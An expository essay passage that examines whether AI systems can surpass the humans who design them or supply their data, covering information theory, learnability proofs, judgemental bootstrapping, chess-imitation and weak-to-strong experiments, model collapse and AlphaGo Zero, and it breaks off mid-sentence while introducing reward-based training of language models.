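One reason is that several options can be equally good. A traveller from Johannesburg to Cairo might find two direct flights with the same price and the same utility. Marwala suggests that a machine should then pick at random, and he counts this as subjectivity. If so, this kind of subjectivity is harmless, because the other flight would have been no better.

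Another reason is that goals conflict. A stronger aircraft is heavier and burns more fuel, so someone has to decide how much fuel the extra strength is worth. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, and Marwala is right that choosing a point on it is a value judgement. But that judgement is about goals and doesn't limit how well a machine can serve them. Suppose an engineer's design has a strength of 100 and burns 50 units of fuel, and a machine finds one with a strength of 110 that burns 45. The machine's design is better however strength and economy are weighted, as long as both count for something.

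Designers also choose how many variables a model uses. Too few leave out useful information, while too many make the model needlessly complex and less accurate. Marwala calls this choice subjective as well, but a designer can build versions with different numbers of variables, test them on data held back from training, and keep the one with the smallest error.

His last reason is that subjective people produce the training data. Human weakness can reach a machine this way, as with the estate agent who trains a model on valuations instead of sale prices. How much gets through depends on whether people's errors cancel out or all go in the same direction, which we can't determine by arguing in principle.

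### Why every learner needs built-in assumptions

In the 1990s the mathematician David Wolpert proved a set of results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. A simple version concerns a learner that sees the correct labels, 0 or 1, for some inputs and must predict the labels of the rest. If every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, then

average accuracy on unseen inputs = 1/2,

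whatever method the learner uses.

Suppose eight houses are for sale, and each will sell either above or below its asking price. A learner sees the results for five of them. The other three can turn out in 2³ = 8 ways, and a given house sells above its asking price in four of those. If all eight ways are equally likely, any prediction about that house has a 50% chance of being right, so the learner gets 1.5 of the three right on average, whether it studied the first five sales or ignored them.

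To do better than this, a learner has to treat some patterns as more likely than others before it sees any data. Researchers call such assumptions inductive biases. For example, a convolutional network, often used for images, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumption that an ear looks the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that although no model is best for an arbitrary problem, a good model exists for any particular function a computer can calculate.

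A machine can be better at a task than the people who supply its assumptions. An assumption has to suit the world, and a person can supply a suitable one without being good at the task. Someone who knows that a bird is the same bird wherever it appears in a photograph may be unable to tell a hundred species apart, but a network built on that assumption can learn to do so from labelled pictures.

The theorem also applies to people, who are learners too. If every labelling of the world were equally likely, human experts would do no better than chance. They do better because the world has regularities and human brains come with assumptions that suit some of them. A machine whose assumptions suited the world better would have an advantage over human experts.

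Designers' poor assumptions can limit a machine's performance. Genewein and colleagues explain that strong built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, let a system learn from less data but usually lower the best performance it can reach across a wide range of tasks. More computing power cannot remove that limit, just as it cannot turn the estate agent's straight line into a curve. Designers can reduce the problem by building in weaker assumptions and having the system learn the rest from a large, varied body of data.

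### Information and computation

A more mathematical version of "nothing comes out which has not been put in" uses a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that someone has collected, and Y anything computed from X alone, such as a trained model. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

I(X; W), the mutual information between X and W, measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. For example, if a camera was too far away to capture a number plate, no software can recover the number from the photograph alone.

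The argument against machines runs as follows:

1. A trained model is the result of a computation on its training data.
2. No computation on data can add information about the world.
3. People produced the data.
4. Therefore a model cannot know more about the world than people do.

The first two premises are true of a model that only processes a fixed dataset, but not of a system that runs experiments, since each measurement brings in new data. Even for a fixed dataset, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can record things they don't understand and can have information without having worked out what it implies.

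The number 8051 is the product of two primes. It determines them, so in the language of information theory, anyone who has the number already has all the information about its factors, but most people can't say what the factors are. Trying the primes in order from 2 means ruling out 22 of them before reaching 83, which divides 8051 and leaves 97. It is much faster to notice that 8051 is 49 less than 8100, because 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Neither approach uses any further data. They differ in the amount of work and the quality of the method, and a machine can be ahead of people in both. Factoring the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long takes so much work that widely used encryption depends on the difficulty.

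In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that information theory gives odd results about learning because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short. Together with some random numbers, they determine the result of training. By the usual measures of information, AlphaZero therefore learned almost nothing, even though its network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

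They propose a measure for observers with limited time. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to record the data X using the program. They call the length of the winning program epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can find in the data. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

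Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, would look after 48 steps. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned everything there was to learn, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power and extracted far more structure than under either of the others, so repeatedly applying an eight-bit rule had produced a great deal to learn.

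The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves or the final position first. Both orders contain the same information, but the models that saw the final position first had a harder task, because they had to work out how the game could have got there. They later did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

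### Whether human-like thinking is too hard to learn

Extracting something from data can also take a prohibitive amount of work, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that this is true of human-like thinking. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data and can use any learning method that exists or ever will.

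Ingenia's data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation described by a string of up to n bits and b is something a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

An algorithm that chooses at random scores |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia needs only a small probability δ(n) of finding an algorithm that beats this score by a small margin ε(n). Both numbers may shrink as situations become more complex, provided they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If only one of two possible behaviours were human-like, an algorithm that chose it 51% of the time could be good enough.

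Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that no method can solve this problem in a feasible amount of time as n grows. The proof relies on the assumption, shared by most computer scientists, that no efficient methods exist for a large class of problems called NP-hard. It also uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in this sense. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether, for a set of examples labelled 0 or 1, some short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

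Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. One could give it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviours, run it many times, and test each resulting program on new examples. If any program did clearly better than chance, the first possibility would be true; otherwise, the second would be. This would solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly. If the assumption holds, that is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

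Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it properly. Van Rooij repeated in 2026, in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, that technology companies won't even get close, however much they spend on training.

Guerzhoy found the gap in this proof. The examples in Hirahara's puzzle can come from any source a computer can sample efficiently, so the proof rules out only a method that works for every such source. Ingenia needs a method that works for human behaviour, which is highly structured; a record of human chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. It does not settle whether a fast method can learn to behave like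 a person.

Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already do. Every step of the proof still follows if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

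One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes functions as hard as Hirahara's. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations. Including the written steps in the data may make the learning problem much easier, while deliberately omitting them may make it as artificial as predicting a coded message without the key. He does not claim to have shown that human-like thinking is learnable. A proof either way would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

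His objection seems to refute the theorem as it stands. But even a sound version would only be about how closely machines can resemble people, so it would not show that people are more rational than any machine we could build. A program that avoided every common human mistake would do badly on Ingenia's test in situations where everyone makes those mistakes.

### Whether machines can form new concepts

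Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis formulated by one of them, Alexander Lerchner, that machines can reason well with the concepts people give them but cannot come up with new ones. On this view, people turned their experience of the world into concepts such as force and cause and wrote about them, and a model trained on that writing can recombine the concepts very quickly. Forming new ones, the hypothesis goes, takes an agent with experiences who can connect symbols to physical reality.

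Genewein and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no human reader of those texts could have done it either. Newton published his laws in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In between, generations of scientists developed new mathematics and made measurements that nobody in Newton's time could have made. A fair test would give the machine the same instruments and the same two centuries. The thought experiment suggests that old text is not enough to discover modern physics, which is a limit of the data rather than of machines. Genewein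 and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question and suggest that systems might overcome it by learning from raw sensor data and interaction with the world. Their new ideas would then have to wait for experiments, as people's ideas do.

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a related argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They hold that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a theory that goes against the available data and then test it with experiments. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the record was mostly failures, and prominent scientists doubted that a heavy machine could fly. The Wright brothers believed it could, worked out which problems they had to solve, and tested their solutions.

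A model that only predicted the next entry in that record might well have predicted another failure, and so might a person who only read it. The Wrights' advantage came from building and testing, which a machine can also do if it proposes designs, tries them in a wind tunnel or a simulator, and learns from the results. Many people have held theories against the evidence and been wrong, but believing in flight in 1900 was rational for someone with good reasons to think the earlier failures were avoidable. A machine could in principle weigh the same reasons.

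Recent papers disagree about the limits of current models. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites an argument by Zahavy that language models struggle with leaps like the one from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of image-recognition networks fell to chance on specially constructed pictures once these were large enough, and presents this as evidence for the abstraction barrier. But a network can fail at one artificial visual task for many reasons, so this result is far from showing that machines cannot form scientific concepts.

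On the other side, *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) challenges the idea that only a reasoner in continuous contact with the physical world can invent explanations. If concepts only have to come originally from creatures with bodies, language models meet the condition, because people wrote their training data. If the claim is that the reasoner itself needs a body, one documented case of a model inventing an explanation would refute it, though it would not show that models do this often. AI systems have also produced new mathematics, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups (mentioned by Genewein and colleagues). Because a proof can combine old concepts without adding a new one, this is stronger evidence against a limit on reasoning than against a limit on concepts.

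### Students, teachers and the difficulty of prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to such arguments on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that students can surpass their teachers. A student can learn a teacher's methods and use them faster and with fewer mistakes, or combine several of them into a new one. Deep Blue did some of what its programmers tried to do at the chessboard, such as considering how a game might continue, but much more quickly and accurately.

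A model trained on human writing also learns to predict human mistakes, but it doesn't have to share them. A maths teacher may know that many pupils will get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, by adding the tops and bottoms separately. The teacher can predict this answer without believing it, and predicts it better by understanding both the right method and the wrong one.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky asks whether predicting all the text on the internet could require more intelligence than any of its writers had. One example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer only has to pick 83 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads 8051 and has to predict what comes next must find the factors, which is much harder. Detective stories are similar. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who observed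 that a model able to predict the murderer's name must have worked out the crime from the evidence, whereas the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues.

Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea directly. A simple program generated sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, using a table of the chances that one symbol would follow another. A language model was given part of the table and had to predict each symbol from the ones before it. To do this well, it had to use the visible part of the table and estimate the rest from earlier symbols. The model learned to do both, and its accuracy matched the theoretical value for combining the two methods. The generating program never estimated anything, because it had the whole table.

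This refutes the claim that a model trained by prediction can only learn abilities that were used in producing its data, but it doesn't show that training will always find the ability that prediction requires. In another of their experiments, the model had to work out hidden bits that had gone through rule 30, and the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of those bits. Nobody should expect a language model to learn to factor enormous numbers just because someone posted a list of them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies similarly failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

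A model's written answer can also differ from the one it could work out. If a base model is continuing what looks like a struggling pupil's homework, the most likely answer to 1/2 + 1/3 may be 2/5, even if the model could calculate 5/6. To get 5/6, someone would have to change the text or train the model further.

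## Experiments on learning from human examples

Researchers can test whether a model outperforms the people it imitates by training it on examples from people of known skill and comparing its performance with theirs. The earliest such tests used formulas with only a few adjustable numbers.

### Formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each had rated the same 861 patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the scores, to match that clinician's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Of the 29 formulas, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses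 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation) was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they predicted better than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

The reason is that people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired or distracted may rate a patient differently from how they would have rated the same scores the day before. We can think of each rating as the clinician's usual policy plus a random error. The error has nothing to do with the patient's condition, so it can only dilute whatever is right in the policy:

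corr(rating, truth) = corr(policy, truth) × SD(policy) / SD(rating),

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies. Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 4 and the random error has one of 3. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5, so a policy that would correlate 0.40 with the truth produces ratings that correlate only 0.32. A formula fitted to hundreds of ratings averages out most of the error and gets close to the policy.

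The formula also loses something, because a clinician may notice combinations of scores that a weighted sum cannot express. By a rough estimate from Goldberg's figures, departures from the formula lowered the typical clinician's correlation by about 0.07, and the useful part of those departures restored about 0.04.

Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping. Nine years later the psychologist Robyn Dawes listed several replications in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one of them, students' predictions of other students' grades had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, and formulas fitted to those predictions reached 0.50. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers beat their own formulas at predicting bankruptcies, but the formulas did better after Goldberg rescaled some lopsided variables.

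Dawes also showed that the experts contributed less to the formulas than it seemed. He and a colleague built 10,000 formulas for each task with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each variable counted. On average these did about as well as the formulas fitted to people's judgments, with correlations of 0.30 on Goldberg's task and 0.51 on the grades. Equal weights did better, at 0.34 and 0.60. So the clinicians' skill at weighing the scores added almost nothing, and most of the gain came from adding up the evidence in the same way every time. People still had to choose what to measure and know whether each measurement counted for or against the outcome, and Dawes thought their expertise lay there.

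Goldberg also reduced random error by averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical formula. Fitting a formula to the average did not improve the correlation further, presumably because averaging had already cancelled out most of the random error.

### When a majority is better than its members

Voting works in much the same way as averaging. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

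0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If three people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352), and adding more voters would lower that figure further.

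The voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If all three people learned from the same textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right no more often than each of them. An imitator that works like a vote will therefore remove errors that differ from person to person, keep errors that everyone shares, and amplify errors that most people make most of the time. Goldberg quoted an earlier warning that a formula fitted to several judges will preserve any misconception they share. Language models show some well-known human biases, as one would expect if those biases are common in their training text.

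### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for the same effect in a neural network. They trained transformers with 50 million adjustable numbers to predict the next character in written records of human chess games. They drew the games from about a billion on the website Lichess, covering ten months. Each model, which they called a ChessFormer, was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models received only the moves and the result of each game, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

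Zhang and colleagues say that a model achieves transcendence if it scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its data. In symbols, let *f₁*, ..., *fₖ* be the experts, each of whom plays the possible moves *y* in a position *x* with certain probabilities, and let R(*f*) be the average reward that *f* earns. The model *f̂* transcends them if

R(*f̂*) > max R(*fᵢ*).

They then prove that plain imitation can't achieve this, if each expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. A perfect imitator plays each move as often as the experts do on average:

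*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*).

Its average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, (1/*k*) Σ R(*fᵢ*), which can't be larger than the best expert's reward. A bigger network or more games would not help, because the proof already assumes perfect imitation.

Changing how the model picks a move after training gets around the proof. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the moves to which it assigns the highest probability. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the model almost always plays the most probable move.

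Suppose a position has one good move and two blunders. Two players each find the good move 40% of the time. When they miss it, one always makes the first blunder and the other always makes the second. A model that imitates both players gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

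Each player usually gets this position wrong, but their mistakes differ, so the good move is still the most common choice. Low temperature turns the model's prediction of the players' moves into something close to a majority vote among them.

To measure their models' strength, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them, so the model capped at 1000 should score at least that well against anyone whose games it learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

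Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games that the 1000-capped model played, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the way weak players lose. They play reasonable moves for a while and then blunder, and different players make different blunders.

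Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-capped model failed because its data were less diverse. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher caps. But they compared only three datasets, and the two models that succeeded also stopped at about 1500. A small network playing without a board might have trouble getting past that level whatever games it learned from.

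The experiment shows that an imitator can beat the best of the people it imitates, at least when those people are weak chess players. It gives no reason to expect a model trained this way on grandmasters' games to beat grandmasters by a similar margin. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

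Voting isn't the only way to get more out of a group than its best member has. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three routes:

- Denoising. The experts make different mistakes, and the model cancels them out.
- Selection. The experts know different subjects, and the model gives the answer of whoever knows the subject at hand.
- Generalisation. No expert knows the answer, but the model works it out by combining what several of them know.

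To test these, they took a large network of facts from a real database and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could have already been trained on them. They then simulated experts, each with a different and mostly inaccurate version of the network, and had them write short paragraphs as training data.

In the denoising experiment, each expert had only 20% of the facts right. A small language model (GPT-2, from 2019) trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. On each question, about 20 experts give the right answer while the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones, so the right answer usually gets the most votes. The three voters who were each right 40% of the time did worse together than alone because they had only two answers to choose from, so their mistakes all landed on the same one. At temperature 1, the model's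 accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as the proof implies.

Selection can beat every expert even at temperature 1, because it drops the assumption that all the experts are equally likely to have written about any given question. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes only about law and the cryptographer only about cryptography, a model that imitates what it reads scores 90%. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

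E[(*rₐ*(*x*) − *r_b*(*x*)) · (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0,

where *r*(*x*) is how well an expert does on question *x* and *g* is the probability that a text about *x* comes from that expert. In words, people must tend to write more than others do about the things they know better. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about what they didn't know. How well this works on real text depends on the topic. People who write about tax law usually know some, but plenty of people write about nutrition.

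Generalisation proved much harder. One expert might know who Ana's employer is, and another might know who founded that company, but neither can name the founder of Ana's employer. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge correctly. Simple guessing strategies would have scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised the figure to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step (the employer's name) before answering, it scored more than 60%. Writing it down splits the question into two, each of which some expert could have answered.

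These experiments used invented facts and simulated experts whose mistakes the researchers designed, so the percentages are weak evidence about any commercial model. They do show that a model can answer questions that none of its sources could, although every answer combined facts that someone had written down. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy leaves out what they call skill discovery, which presumably means acquiring an ability that was not in the sources even in pieces. The closest example so far is Finzi and colleagues' symbol-prediction task, where the model learned to estimate probabilities that the program generating its data had simply looked up.

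### Strong students with weak teachers

People often train models on labels, such as a judgement that one answer is better than another. If models become more capable than the people who label their data, the labels will contain mistakes that the model could in principle have avoided. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI imitated this situation by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

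(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier model. This rose to nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

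The students picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have repeated some errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

GPT-4 did not learn all this from its weak teacher. It had already read an enormous amount of human text, and the labels served largely to indicate which of its existing abilities the task called for. Burns and colleagues list this as a limitation, since abilities beyond anything in human text might be harder to draw out in this way. The experiment is still informative about whether a designer's weakness passes to a machine, because the students outperformed their poor teacher even though it held them back, sometimes badly.

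Li and Cai (2026) later proved, in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, that for a class of simple students, which of the teacher's errors the student learns depends on which it can represent, not on their size. Suppose the estate agent's valuations, used as labels, are too high on sunny days and too low on rainy ones. A model given only floor area cannot reproduce that pattern, so with enough houses the errors average out. If the agent instead overvalues large houses, the model will learn to do the same. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

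A student can outperform its teacher even when the two have exactly the same architecture and training rule. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove this in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but generally only if the student is trained on an intermediate number of the teacher's labels. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's random errors. They cite a large study of language models that found the same pattern, in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long.

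How much a student can improve on its teacher depends on the setup. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that, for one type of network and target, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

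Newer methods have closed much of the gap that Burns and colleagues reported. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answer was right, and kept only the labels the network rated most reliable. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on these labels did as well as students trained on correct answers in five of eight settings, better in one and worse in two. Training the network requires correct answers to some other set of questions, so the method still depends on reliable information from outside.

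The students again had much of their ability before this training. The largest student scored 79.4% beforehand and 87.1% afterwards, while its teacher scored 52.6%. A billion-parameter model that served as both student and teacher is a more telling case. Training on its own filtered answers raised its score from 43.1% to 50.5%, slightly above the 49.6% it reached when trained on correct answers.

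In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. One test used a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. The best existing method that the researchers tuned by hand recovered 23% of the gap, while a method that the agents devised recovered 97%. However, both models were small, and when the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on a commercial model, it gained only half a percentage point, which could have been due to chance.

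### Models trained on other models' output

Even if a student can beat its teacher, repeating the process with each model learning from the last can seriously degrade the results. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on text the first had produced, and continued in the same way. The output got worse with each generation, until a passage that began with medieval architecture turned into a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

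When each model learns only from text written by the one before it, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, a model trained only on the new text cannot learn the word, and neither can any later model in the chain. Low temperature speeds up the loss because it makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely. This helps when the rare answers are mistakes but hurts when they are right.

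This might seem to support the view that machines depend on people for everything of value in them. But the experiment threw away almost everything that people had written after the first generation, and developers have no need to do that. When Shumailov and colleagues kept just a tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. In a simple regression problem, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the first model's error is E, the tenth model's is 10E. If the data accumulate instead, the error after *n* generations is

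E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*²),

which is about 1.55E for the tenth model and never exceeds 1.65E. They found the same contrast in language models and image generators, where error kept rising under replacement but not under accumulation.

Keeping the original data stops a model from getting much worse, but it doesn't make the model better than the people who wrote the data. The model can surpass them only if something separates good output from bad, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter does, or as the rules of chess do when a program learns by playing against itself.

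## Experiments on learning from reward

The rules of Go, like those of chess, determine who won each finished game, so a program can measure its progress without consulting human players. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way, without using any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the program in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They also trained a second network of the same design on human games, which allows an unusually direct comparison between learning from examples and learning from reward.

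### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability P for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its adjustable numbers start out random, and so does its play. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Search. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each line normally ends at a position that the search has not examined before, and the network estimates who is winning there.
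2. Self-play. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves by search, until the rules determine a winner.
3. Retraining. The training code adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The new network then guides the next round of search.

In each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

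Q + *c* · P · √T / (1 + N),

where N is the number of times the search has tried the move, Q is the average estimate after those tries, T is the number of tries of all moves together, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.1. After 80 tries of A and 20 of B, the average estimates are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.35, so the search turns to B. The network initially favoured A, but looking ahead suggests that B is better. If the search ends up trying B more often, retraining will raise B's probability.

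Apart from a small penalty on large weights, retraining minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log P,

where *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and π is the probability that the search gave each move. The second term is the same objective that Silver and colleagues used for imitating human players. Here the network imitates its own search, which plays much better than the network does alone. In the final version, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, and the network with search had a rating of 5,185. Whenever the network improves, so does the player it imitates.

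After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to an even earlier version, co-wrote the paper on AlphaGo Zero. His skill could influence the program only through its design choices, which included no advice on how to play.

### The same network trained on human games

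Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero on amateur games from an internet Go server. On professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves and AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0%. But when both networks played with search, AlphaGo Zero was stronger within 24 hours of starting to train from random moves. Predicting professionals' moves and playing well are different skills, and the training objective determined which one each network was better at.

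Examples from professionals might have improved the human-trained network's play, but there is some evidence that they wouldn't have been enough. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then learned from reward, beat top professionals in all 60 of its online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so human examples may not fully explain the difference.

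AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a way of capturing stones in a zigzag across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is a fair description of its Go strategy. Its designers left out even the standard advice against filling in one's own safe spaces, which every earlier program had used. But they still supplied the rules, the reward for winning, the search method, and a network architecture borrowed from image recognition. They also told the program that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

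DeepMind soon applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. The resulting program, AlphaZero, beat the leading program in each game, as well as a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. A later program, MuZero, did about as well while planning with a learned model of the game instead of the rules, though someone still had to define winning.

### Rewarding a language model for correct answers

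Developers can reward a language model in much the same way wherever a program can check its work, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer to a math problem or by running tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training code then calculates

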